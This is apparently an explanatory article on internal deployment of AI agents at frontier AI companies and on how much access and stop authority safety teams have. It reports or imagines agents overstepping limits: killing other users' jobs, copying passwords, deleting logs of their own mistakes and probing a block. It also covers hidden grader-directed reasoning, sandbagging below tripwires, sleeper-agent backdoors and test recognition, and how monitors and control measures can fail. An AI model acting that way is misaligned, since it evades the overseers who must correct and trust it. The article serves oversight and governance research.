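# Safety teams' access to and authority over AI agents used inside frontier AI companies

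## Internal deployment and the staff who check it

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that built it. Frontier AI companies are the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose models, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among them. They often use a new model internally before releasing it to customers. Employees use it to write code, run experiments and carry out long tasks. A model is an agent when it works through such a task in many steps, using tools such as a code terminal, a browser or the company's servers. The companies also employ people to find out whether these agents are dangerous, and each company decides how much access those employees have and what they have the authority to stop.

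Most of the literature takes its definition of internal deployment from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for hidden misbehaviour. The report defines it as making a system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that Meta's safety framework uses nearly the same phrase. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that a tool still being built is in development, and that deployment starts once the system performs real tasks for the company.

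Because Apollo's definition includes the word "exclusively", it leaves out a model that a company sells to the public and also uses on its own training code. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, therefore count any model that does "privileged tasks" inside the company, whether or not outsiders can use it too. These tasks include AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure. Both definitions cover a new model that does research work and is not yet released, but only the broader one covers last year's model if it is now on public sale and still has wide access to the company's servers.

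### One model in three stages

Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, followed the usual path. The dates come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests.

Anthropic first trained the model on a mix of web text, other datasets and text written by other models. It then did post-training, which turns the raw model into an assistant that behaves as the company wants. During this process, engineers saved snapshots, which are copies of the model at a given moment that staff can run and test while training continues.

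Anthropic opened an early version of the model to its employees on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour safety review. It had never before held such a review ahead of internal use. External deployment, meaning release to customers, partners or the public, followed six weeks later, on 7 April. Anthropic judged the model's hacking skills too risky for general sale, so it gave access only to a limited group of partner organisations for defensive security work.

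These stages are less distinct in practice. Some outside pilot users also had early versions of Mythos Preview, so its use at that stage was not "exclusively" internal. Training and internal use overlapped too: Anthropic changed how it trained the model at several points because of what early versions had done in testing and use inside the company. It had similarly released several snapshots of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to staff during late training, and more people used them over time. The length of the internal stage varies widely. Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it to the public, and Pistillo notes that a company may never release a model outside the company.

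Checking a model before colleagues use it is difficult because internal use may start anew with each snapshot, whereas a product has one launch date. A clean test of one snapshot is only partial evidence about the next. Kwon and Casper expect internal systems to change more continuously than public ones, since no customer depends on a stable version and no release schedule requires a pause for testing.

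### How internal use differs from public use

A model used inside the company tends to have weaker safeguards and wider permissions, and to do more valuable work, than one used outside it. The evidence for these three differences is uneven. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues called their own account of safeguards and permissions speculative, because outsiders could see almost nothing of how companies ran their models internally. Nine months later, Kwon and Casper stated the same differences with less hedging, though they too drew largely on what companies had chosen to disclose.

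The firmest evidence about safeguards concerns research. Public models are trained to refuse harmful requests, and filters often screen their inputs and outputs. Companies also keep helpful-only versions, which follow instructions without the usual refusals. These are useful for testing because testers learn little from a refusal when they want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview for part of its risk testing. Using such a version in an everyday internal tool would be a problem, because every employee with that tool would then have abilities that the company keeps from the public.

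It is harder to say whether the ordinary assistant on an employee's screen also has weaker safeguards. Stix and colleagues argue that incentives point that way, because safeguards often reduce capability, and the fear of angry customers and bad press that pushes a company to make its public products safe is weaker for internal ones. This is only an inference, though a reasonable one. A plainer reason to expect rougher behaviour inside is that employees get the model before it is finished. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all involving earlier versions.

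Permissions are what a model can access and do. Stix and colleagues sort them loosely into reading (the company's code, its data, perhaps the details of its security), writing (new code, including code that will train the next model) and executing (running that code, changing datasets, starting jobs on the company's computers). Public agents have permissions too, but on the customer's systems. An agent inside the developer may work close to the model's own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the tools that staff use to monitor it. In one incident from the Mythos Preview card, a researcher asked an early version of the model to end a single evaluation job that had stopped producing useful results. The model ended every similar job on the server, including other users' jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful.

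Employees can also have wider permissions over the model. Outside users reach it through a fixed interface that logs and limits what they do. Kwon and Casper write that some insiders can rewrite its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request, or connect it to other AI systems that then call on one another with little human involvement. Companies can also limit which employees have access. Stix and colleagues distinguish models open to the whole company from those open only to selected teams or to leadership. Restricting access leaves fewer people able to misuse the model, but it may also exclude the safety staff.

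The last difference is the work the model does. In the simplest internal uses, it answers questions and drafts text, much as it would for anyone. In more advanced uses, it takes over part of a project or, like a colleague, runs a whole project alone. An AI company's most valuable project is building its next model. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for new releases of Codex. Unlike a mistake in a customer's spreadsheet, a mistake in training code can pass into the next model and then into whatever that model helps to build, which is why Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as upstream of public deployment.

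These differences can occur separately. For example, a publicly sold model with all its usual safeguards poses a different risk once someone gives it write access to a training pipeline. Charnock and colleagues' broader definition covers this case.

### Who the safety staff are

Safety staff are the employees whose job is to find and reduce the risks of the company's models. They work on alignment, interpretability, security, evaluation and monitoring. Companies divide this work differently, and these names describe kinds of work more than departments. Anthropic drew on staff from the first three for its check of Mythos Preview in February.

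Alignment researchers study how a model behaves, especially whether it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims or uses means its developers did not intend. Anthropic concluded, for example, that Mythos Preview's worst actions were attempts to finish a task by methods nobody wanted, with no hidden goal behind them. To find such behaviour, the researchers read transcripts and run automated audits, in which simulated users put the model through many invented situations.

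Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal activity while it works, because the model's own account of itself is incomplete. Current models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before an answer or action and is useful to anyone checking an agent. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's chain of thought was generally legible and predictive of what the model then did. But in a small number of training episodes, the company's researchers found internal signs that the model was reasoning about how a grader would score its work, and none of this reasoning appeared in the chain of thought.

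Evaluation staff test whether a model can break into computer systems, assist with biological weapons, or carry out AI research unaided. The company uses their results in applying its frontier safety policy, the published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. These policies set capability thresholds. One of Anthropic's concerns AI that speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in preparation, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, and acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve. Companies may also publish risk reports on the dangers their models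 pose and the safeguards against them.

Monitoring staff watch models in actual use by reviewing logs of what agents wrote, which commands they ran and which files they touched. No team could read all of these logs, so software or another model usually reviews them first. A monitor can run live and block an action, or run afterwards and report what happened.

Security staff protect the model weights, the passwords and keys, and the sandboxes, which are sealed-off computers where a model can act without reaching anything important. Much of this work began long before AI agents existed and was meant to stop human thieves. The same controls also restrict agents, and the staff who can cancel an employee's credentials in an emergency can often cancel an agent's.

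### Studying, monitoring and stopping

This work requires three separate powers. The first is to study a model before colleagues use it, which takes a snapshot, often a helpful-only version, computing time and, above all, a gap of days between when the snapshot is ready and when staff get it. The second is to monitor a model in use, which takes the logs and chain of thought from every team's agents, including those of teams that would prefer privacy. The third is to restrict or stop a model. Someone must be able to remove a permission, reduce the number of users or shut the model down, and must have the authority to do so when a research deadline is at stake.

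A single episode can require a company to study a model beforehand, observe it in use, and have the power to act on what it sees. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model trained for very long tasks, which failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI noticed the failures during use, paused access, built new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole run of actions, and then restored limited access.

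Different people may hold the powers to test an agent before launch, read its logs and stop it. At a hypothetical company, the alignment team has a snapshot of a new coding agent for three days before launch and writes a careful report, but it receives no logs after launch. The monitoring team receives every log. Late on a Saturday, one of its analysts sees the agent copy a password it does not need and start a batch of jobs under another team's name. She cannot cancel the password or halt the jobs because only the head of infrastructure can approve that, and he is asleep. A security engineer on night duty has standing permission to cut off any process that looks suspicious. But he has never tested this model and does not see the agent's logs, so he takes the jobs for ordinary weekend work and the agent keeps running until Monday.

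Authority also varies in strength. The analyst has a right to advise, which lets her raise an alarm. A veto is stronger because it lets its holder block a decision that others want to take, such as opening a new model to staff. The alignment team could have delayed the launch if it had held a veto, but a veto over launches would not have helped the analyst on Saturday night. She lacked stop authority, the power to halt a model already in use or in training without a manager's consent, which the security engineer had but had no reason to use.

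To stop an AI system, a safety team needs both the technical means and the organisational authority, and it may have only one of them. An engineer may know the command that ends a training run but also know that he would be fired for using it without being asked. Or a policy may give a safety team the right to halt an agent while another department holds the credentials needed to do it. If only the company's leaders have both, safety staff can only ask them to stop a model.

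## Why automated AI research starts inside the companies

An AI company can use its newest model before anyone else can. AI research is among the most valuable work the model can do, and much of it needs code, data and computing power that only the company has. Competition gives the company a reason to put the model to work at once, and perhaps a reason to delay its release. The model's work then goes into its successor. If all of this is true, the company's safety staff may be the only people who can check the model before its work has lasting effects, which is the argument for giving them early access to it.

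Stix and colleagues made most of this argument in April 2025, when it was largely a forecast. Figures are now available to test it, though most come from the companies themselves.

### The head start

Almost by definition, a company has its own model before anyone else does. The length of this head start can vary, and so can whether staff do real work with the model during it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, puts the internal period at weeks or months, which companies spend on safety testing, evaluation and further changes to the model.

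By autumn 2026, Anthropic had several unreleased models at once. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent a small team to Anthropic for eleven weeks to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, the team learned of three recent unreleased models. One had finished training in July, another in August or September, and the newest in September or October. Employees were already using the most capable of them in their work.

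The argument is strongest for the leading companies, because a company that trails the field has less of a head start. If a rival already sells a stronger model, outsiders have had the chance to study something at least as capable, so the abilities of the trailing company's model are no longer new. Its safety staff still have work to do, because outsiders know nothing about that model's particular faults.

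### Why the company puts the model to work on research

Stix and colleagues reason that AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable labour, so a model that can do some of their work is worth most to the company that employs them. Anthropic's use of its own computing power fits this argument. In a filing for its stock-market listing, the company valued internal use of its Claude models at the prices it charges customers. In April 2026, that value passed its monthly staff costs, excluding pay in shares, as Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The value grew more than 250-fold between January and September. List prices probably exceed what the use costs Anthropic, and the total includes departments such as sales, but this is still a lot of computing power to keep from paying customers.

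OpenAI has disclosed a similar trend. In six months it raised the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. The figure is OpenAI's own. The share must have started at 1% or less, and if it started well below that, it could still be small.

Only some research needs a company's private resources. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an article from June 2026, describes a task that nobody outside the company could have given a model. A routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours it found the one debugging flag responsible. Anthropic estimates that this work would normally have taken two to three days.

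The same article also gives a contrary example, in which agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In roughly a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, which a university group could afford. But the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and finding out why would require experiments on such models. So outsiders can do AI research with public models, but research on the frontier models themselves mostly has to happen inside the companies that have them.

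Competition gives companies a motive to automate AI research internally. Stix and colleagues expected a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the company furthest ahead uses its models to get further ahead. Anthropic has since made a similar claim to investors, writing in the filing that Rai describes that each version of Claude helps to build the next, "continuously accelerating our pace of development and further strengthening our leadership position". A company seeking investment has reason to make this loop sound powerful, but the passage does show what Anthropic hopes to gain from it.

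So far, there is much less evidence that competition makes companies hold models back from the public than that it makes them use models early inside the company. Stix and colleagues thought it might delay release, because rivals can't learn from a model that hasn't been released. But companies have a strong reason to release models, because sales help pay for the next one. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2024. The best-known delays of 2026 also had other stated causes: Anthropic's worry about the hacking skills of Mythos Preview, and US government restrictions on two later models, Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Companies do guard information for competitive reasons. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers go faster.

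### How much of the research AI already does

A model can affect its successor in several ways. Rai lists the jobs that Anthropic increasingly gives to Claude: running experiments, generating and processing training data, automating evaluations and safety audits, and writing and reviewing code. Training data shapes how the next model behaves, and a flawed audit could let a fault through. Transformer describes how a misaligned model could do harm subtly, by fudging some numbers or steering researchers towards a dead end. The size of the danger depends on how much of this work models do and how closely people direct it, and the available measures differ widely.

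The most quoted figures are about code. By its own counts, Anthropic attributed to Claude more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, and over 90% of contributions by September. The May figure is conservative in one respect, because the company's method misses some of Claude's code and the remainder includes files that no human typed either. But the share of lines is weak evidence of who decided what to build, and the volume of code is an even worse guide. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, while no estimate of the company's research progress has risen by anything close to that. Anthropic had already called an earlier figure, of eight times, "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain.

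Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, first published in September 2026, measures more directly who does the research. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic calls this level "leads", which is a strong word for work that a person still prompts and supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records.

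OpenAI made a comparable claim in September 2026, in a post titled *Research acceleration*. By its own measurements, the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and set the research priorities.

People remain the limiting factor at Anthropic. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* summarises an October 2026 company study which found that agents' combined working hours overtook those of human staff in March. Yet agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Human code review had become a bottleneck by June.

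The evidence for models' independent research judgement is weaker than the evidence for their coding ability. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions because the researcher had chosen a poor next step, then showed models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate judge model, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The figure for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model the previous November, was 51%. On another 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

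The study of weak supervisors went further, since the agents ran a whole project and designed every experiment. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the agents never had to decide what was worth studying or what would count as success. The study also covers only one project, and Anthropic published the result itself.

None of this settles whether models now improve faster because of AI. Employees do think they work faster. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff at Anthropic was that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, and in informal Slack polls in October the reported figure was around twelve times. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside estimate from before the Mythos announcement, put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at only about 1.6 times. According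 to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gives the polls little weight because staff put little effort into their answers and a faster individual does not make an equally faster company. METR (2026) had raised similar objections in May, when its review of Anthropic's February risk report criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey.

In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The estimate rose in the November assessment, in which METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The central estimate, from an index of benchmark scores, is 1.9 times that rate, with a 95% confidence interval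 of 1.5 to 2.8.

That number is less certain than the interval suggests. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR says the figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR also warns that the tasks are easy to verify and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

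METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, much more tentatively, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that guess is right, the August and November findings are compatible. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is less than a doubling. But Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy, according to a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

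The claim that a model's work shapes the next model is now well supported, at least at Anthropic. The evidence shows people directing a very large amount of work done by models, rather than models doing research alone. People have less and less time to read that work, so a fault could get through well before research is fully automated.

### Who can check the model in time

In principle, people other than safety staff could also check a model in time, because a company can let them in. METR's team saw data on unreleased models and interviewed about fifteen employees. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its employees. But these arrangements depend on the company's consent, and Lorica points out that METR did not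 have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. Assessing how fast research is moving is also different from checking one model before it starts work.

Engineers and researchers who use the model will also notice some faults, but they have their own deadlines, and each sees only a small part of what the model does. Unless the company invites someone else, safety staff are the only people whose job is to check a new model and who can do so before its work spreads.

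### How large the release gap is

Anthropic staff began using Claude Mythos Preview 42 days before the company announced it on 7 April 2026. A trend Anthropic cites gives a sense of how much can change while only insiders have a model. The length of tasks that models can complete doubles roughly every four months. METR measures that length by how long a skilled person would need, and counts a task as within reach when a model succeeds half the time.

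If the length of tasks AI can manage doubles every T days, it grows by a factor of 2^(d/T) over a gap of d days. With a doubling every four months (about 122 days), the factor is about 1.3 for a gap of 42 days and 2 for a gap of four months. The frontier would move from the 12-hour tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 could manage to about 15 hours in the shorter gap and 24 hours in the longer one. On the older trend, with a doubling every seven months, the factors would be about 1.15 and 1.5.

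This calculation assumes that capability inside the company grows steadily and that the public stays a fixed number of days behind, but real models arrive in jumps. When staff get a new model, the gap becomes the full difference between that model and the best one on sale, and it may stay that size until release. If a rival releases a strong model first, the public catches up sooner. The trend is also hard to confirm at this level, because METR put Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. Finally, a model that can do tasks 1.3 times as long is not necessarily 1.3 times as useful for research, or as dangerous.

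Six weeks is also a short gap by recent standards. Mythos was still not on public sale four months after staff first used it. The Anthropic model that finished training in July was unreleased when METR published in early November. That is a gap of three to four months, or a factor of roughly 1.7 to 2 on the same assumptions.

### Whether delaying public release helps

Anthropic delayed the public release of Mythos Preview on safety grounds. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the AI Futures Notes blog, argues against such delays. A model that a company uses to automate AI research influences the aims of later models. If one of those is both misaligned and powerful enough to seize control, testing it before public release may come too late, because the damage began when the company started using its predecessor internally. Delaying public release does not address that risk. It also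 widens the gap between internal and public models, so outside researchers have only weaker models to study, governments learn later what the technology can do, and few people have access to the strongest tools. The author thinks that a limited release to chosen partners misses most of the benefits of a public one.

METR's November estimate shows how outside scrutiny can weaken when some of a company's models are not public. Infobae reports that Anthropic's system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and that METR's figure was higher because it included models not yet released. Without those models, people outside the company were debating its pace without the most important data. thezvi adds that, with only the public models, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed.

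The main objection to early release is that it gives the same abilities to people who would misuse them. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview for defensive work, the model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, and patching them became the bottleneck. Attackers with the same model could have looked for those flaws before anyone had fixed them. The post's author accepts that once models pose a real risk of catastrophe, delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, but considers that risk quite low for Mythos and would have released it soon after training. Anthropic, which had the test results, judged differently. The author finds the case for delay less clear over several years, since wide access also helps defenders and holding models back makes each eventual release a larger jump in ability.

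Another drawback of releasing a model publicly, plausibly the biggest in the author's view, is that other developers can use it for their own AI research or train their models on its outputs. Everyone then moves faster, and the leader has less room to slow down. Restrictions on using public models for frontier AI research might reduce this effect, and Anthropic has begun to try them.

The misuse argument for delaying public release is convincing for the weeks after a model like Mythos is ready, when defenders need time to patch, but it does not justify heavy internal use during those weeks. The author tentatively recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal deployment. For models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, the author proposes reversing the usual order, with public release before the company uses the model for its own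 research. The author gives some weight to the objection that internal use helps a company find out whether a model is aligned, but would rather the company learn this from lower-stakes work than from building the next model.

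## What the 2025 proposals would give safety staff

At the start of 2025, most published safety policies tied a model's main safety tests to its public release. That January, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that this is too late, and that METR's own past evaluations were among those with the wrong focus.

A powerful AI model can harm people who never use it, while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal its weights, and employees may misuse it for ideological or practical reasons. The model may also pursue aims that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights off the company's hardware, and METR notes that this could happen even during training. Testing that begins after weeks of internal use cannot prevent harm done during those weeks. Testing before release works well for cars and children's toys because the main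 risk is to the customer, and it would work for AI too if most of the harm came from malicious users or mass adoption.

If a company ends internal use of a model, employees can no longer misuse it and its agents can no longer act, but the weights still exist and can be stolen. METR therefore considers training much less reversible than either internal use or public release. A safety team whose authority begins when a model is ready for staff has no say in the important decision of whether to train it.

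METR wanted companies to keep their pre-release tests, put more effort into forecasting what a planned model could do, and avoid building one that their safeguards could not handle. At a minimum, companies would test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, secure a model's weights before training a stronger one, and monitor internal use for rogue employees and misaligned agents. There was little public sign of such monitoring. In April 2025, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reviewed what companies had published. In *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, he advised readers to assume that a company cannot see all its internal use unless it specifically says it can.

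METR also asked companies to publish how they decide to train larger models and how they handle the risks of internal use, so that independent experts could scrutinise the measures. It accepted that companies should delay publishing some details, just as security researchers often wait to disclose a software flaw until someone has fixed it. Stronger protection for whistleblowers would help the public trust that a company was following its published policy.

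The essay assigns these duties to companies but not to anyone within them. A company could test a model early, get an alarming result and leave the head of research to decide how to respond. Apollo Research's report, published on 17 April 2025, proposes who should decide.

### A team that tests and a board that decides

Stix and colleagues propose two new bodies. An Internal Deployment Team of company employees would evaluate the model, write a report on it and apply the limits on its use. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would read the report and decide which staff, if any, may use the model and for what. Outside experts or government officials would sit on the board.

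The design gives safety staff, who know the model best, strong power to study it and make a recommendation, but it gives the veto to people with less to gain from using the model. This division is sensible if the worry is that employees will give in to their managers. It also guards against a few testers blocking a useful model because they misread a result.

Three documents bind the team and the board. The first is the frontier safety policy, which most leading companies already had in some form and which Apollo would extend to internal use. It contains tripwires, which are preset capability levels that trigger extra duties for the company once a model crosses them. The policy also covers tests for scheming, where a model hides its real aims from its developers while pursuing them.

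An internal usage policy then sets out who may use the model and for which purposes. It sorts employees into tiers based on their work, which lets a company limit access without shutting out its safety staff. An alignment researcher could use the helpful-only version and inspect the model's internal activity, but would not be allowed to let it write training code. A product engineer could use the ordinary version, with its safeguards on, for a narrow set of coding jobs.

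Finally, an oversight framework sets out how the two bodies work together. It defines what goes to the board, what the board may decide, and how the company checks that staff follow the decision. Without it, any sufficiently senior manager could waive the usage policy.

### What Apollo took from pathogens and chemicals

Much of this comes from industries where the law applies long before a product exists. Stix and colleagues looked at the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the government before holding certain pathogens and toxins, such as the Ebola virus. Each person who handles them needs a legitimate reason for access and individual approval, which includes a background check. Apollo's tiers apply the same idea to models.

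The chemical rules more closely resemble the team's report and the board's decision. A manufacturer must normally notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before making a new chemical, and the agency can restrict the chemical's uses or ban it. A company generally needs an experimental use permit to test an unregistered pesticide in large field trials. The permit allows the trial but not general sale. Apollo's board could likewise permit some uses of a model and refuse others.

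The comparison has limits. The chemical rules exempt small quantities made only for research, and an AI company could say that its internal use is research too. That would stretch the exemption, which assumes that little of the substance exists and few people are exposed to it, whereas a model may write most of a company's code. More seriously, a new chemical stays the same between review and manufacture, while a model may still be in training. Kwon and Casper point out that even where regulation clearly covers internal deployment, it often does not specify which changes to a model require a new assessment. Also, a government agency reviews the chemical, whereas an AI company that voluntarily adopted Apollo's design would write its own tripwires and choose its own board.

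### One model from first test to daily use

Suppose that a company is training a coding agent called Heron and has adopted the design in full. The details below are invented.

1. The frontier safety policy sets a tripwire at 50 out of 100 research engineering tasks, completed without help. A late snapshot of Heron completes 58, so nobody outside the Internal Deployment Team may use it until the board has decided.
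2. The team gets the snapshot, a helpful-only version and ten days. It tests Heron's skill at hacking and AI research, looks for signs of scheming, and tries to get forbidden actions past the company's monitoring software. In 3 of 400 runs, Heron deletes a log that recorded its own mistake.
3. The team writes its report, which covers the results, what it had no time to test, and the limits it recommends. It wants to keep Heron away from any system that stores logs.
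4. The board lets 30 safety researchers study Heron and 200 engineers use it on product code. It refuses a request from the head of research to use Heron on the training code for the next model. The permission runs out after 60 days.
5. The team turns this decision into technical limits. It opens the 230 accounts, blocks Heron from writing to the log servers, and gives it no password for the training cluster. The head of research cannot simply tell an engineer to use Heron there, because the engineer's account will not allow it.
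6. The team then watches Heron at work. Three weeks later, on a Saturday, Heron tries to find a way round the block on the log servers. The team suspends the engineers' access that evening and informs the board on Monday, which must decide whether to restore it.

The suspension on Saturday would be possible only if an oversight framework explicitly granted the power to make it. A board of outside experts can't meet at an hour's notice, so if only the board held a veto, the monitoring analyst still couldn't stop the agent she was watching in the earlier example. The team needs authority to suspend first and explain afterwards, and the head of research should not be able to reverse the suspension in the meantime.

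### Pressure on the team and the board

The company pays and promotes the team's members and often gives them shares. Giving an outside board the final decision partly solves this conflict of interest, because a manager gains less by persuading the team to approve a model. But the board knows only what the team reports, so a manager can still ask for a softer report that describes the three deleted logs as "minor logging errors". The board would then approve Heron without knowing that logs had been deleted.

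Several measures could make it harder to leave testers' findings out of the report. Board members could question testers without their managers present, or pay for their own tests. The whistleblower protection METR calls for would help a tester whose findings had been left out. A permanent internal audit team could compare the report with the test records. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sets out the design choices for such a team.

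Stix and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a company may disband or overrule such a board. Even a board with formal power can have its decisions reversed. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. A board that exists only because of a company policy would be in a weaker position than those directors were.

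A company would find it harder to remove government officials, since it does not employ them, but it could still stop inviting them if the arrangement were voluntary. Outsiders might also never find out if a company gave its own researchers a model that its board had rejected, because, as Kwon and Casper observe, public deployment produces signals that regulators can see and internal deployment does not. If the company released the same model as a product, journalists could at least notice it.

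Apollo proposes telling more people about internal deployments, and its report also sets out who should receive which information. Apollo Research's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* describes how the organisation later argued for transparency measures in a *Time* magazine article with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Transparency can make overruling a board embarrassing, but it doesn't prevent it. It also works only if someone outside the company learns what the board decided, not just what the company did next.

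### Models that never reach the board

The design does nothing about a model that stays below the tripwire, and a model can do so by chance. Suppose that the tripwire is again 50 tasks out of 100, and that a model's true success rate on tasks of this kind is 55%. If each task is an independent trial, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of

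√(100 × 0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 5.

About 13% of the time, the model would score below 50 and would not go to the board, although it should. With the tripwire at 40, the company would miss the same model about once in a thousand tests. The lower tripwire would also send weaker models to the board, which would have more work and might start to approve things by habit.

Apollo Research's paper *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, listed in the same overview, also proposes a version of the lower tripwire. It would base more fine-grained tripwires on "precursory capabilities", smaller abilities that a model needs before it can do the dangerous thing. For example, a model probably has to be able to find passwords and get past a network filter before it can secretly copy itself to another server. Testing for those skills would give an earlier warning than testing whether the model can copy itself.

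A year after Apollo's report, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues proposed a different trigger in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Whenever a company internally deploys a model that is substantially more capable or riskier than before, they want it to write a risk report arguing that the model is safe to deploy. This would catch a model whose dangers nobody foresaw when setting the tripwires. It might also catch an old model with new permissions, which capability tests would not detect. But "substantially" leaves room for argument, and the argument would happen just when colleagues were impatient to use the model. A fixed threshold, such as a score of 50, is cruder but harder to dispute. The two triggers would work well together, with a fixed tripwire for the dangers a company can foresee and a comparison with the previous model for the rest. The proposal also has no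 equivalent of Apollo's board. It is written mainly for companies' own evaluation and safety teams, who would argue that the model is safe in a standard form that suits regulators in California, New York and the European Union.

A model could also stay below a tripwire by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. A model that recognises a test can sandbag to seem less capable, or behave well to seem more trustworthy. Good behaviour during a test misleads the board, but sandbagging is worse in this design because the board may then never hear of the model. People can cause similar failures. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers built "sleeper agent" models that passed safety tests and misbehaved only under specific conditions. A saboteur with access to a model during training might build in the same kind of behaviour.

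Stix and colleagues propose testing for scheming as well as capability, and their discussion of those tests takes sandbagging into account. Their design also relies on limits that hold whether or not the model passed honestly. For example, if Heron has no password for the training cluster, it cannot use one, however well it behaved in the tests. But a model that sandbags to stay below the tripwire never gets those limits, so the company has to check every strong model for sandbagging, including those that seem harmless.

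Like any other test, a test for scheming can fail because the model may recognise it. In May 2026, Apollo Research argued that models' awareness of tests can undermine security assessments, and that evaluators need deeper "white-box" access, which lets them see a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview sometimes thought about its grader without writing this down supports the argument. The need for such access is also a good reason to have employees on the team, since a company will more readily let its own staff look inside an unreleased model than outsiders.

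### What the review would cost

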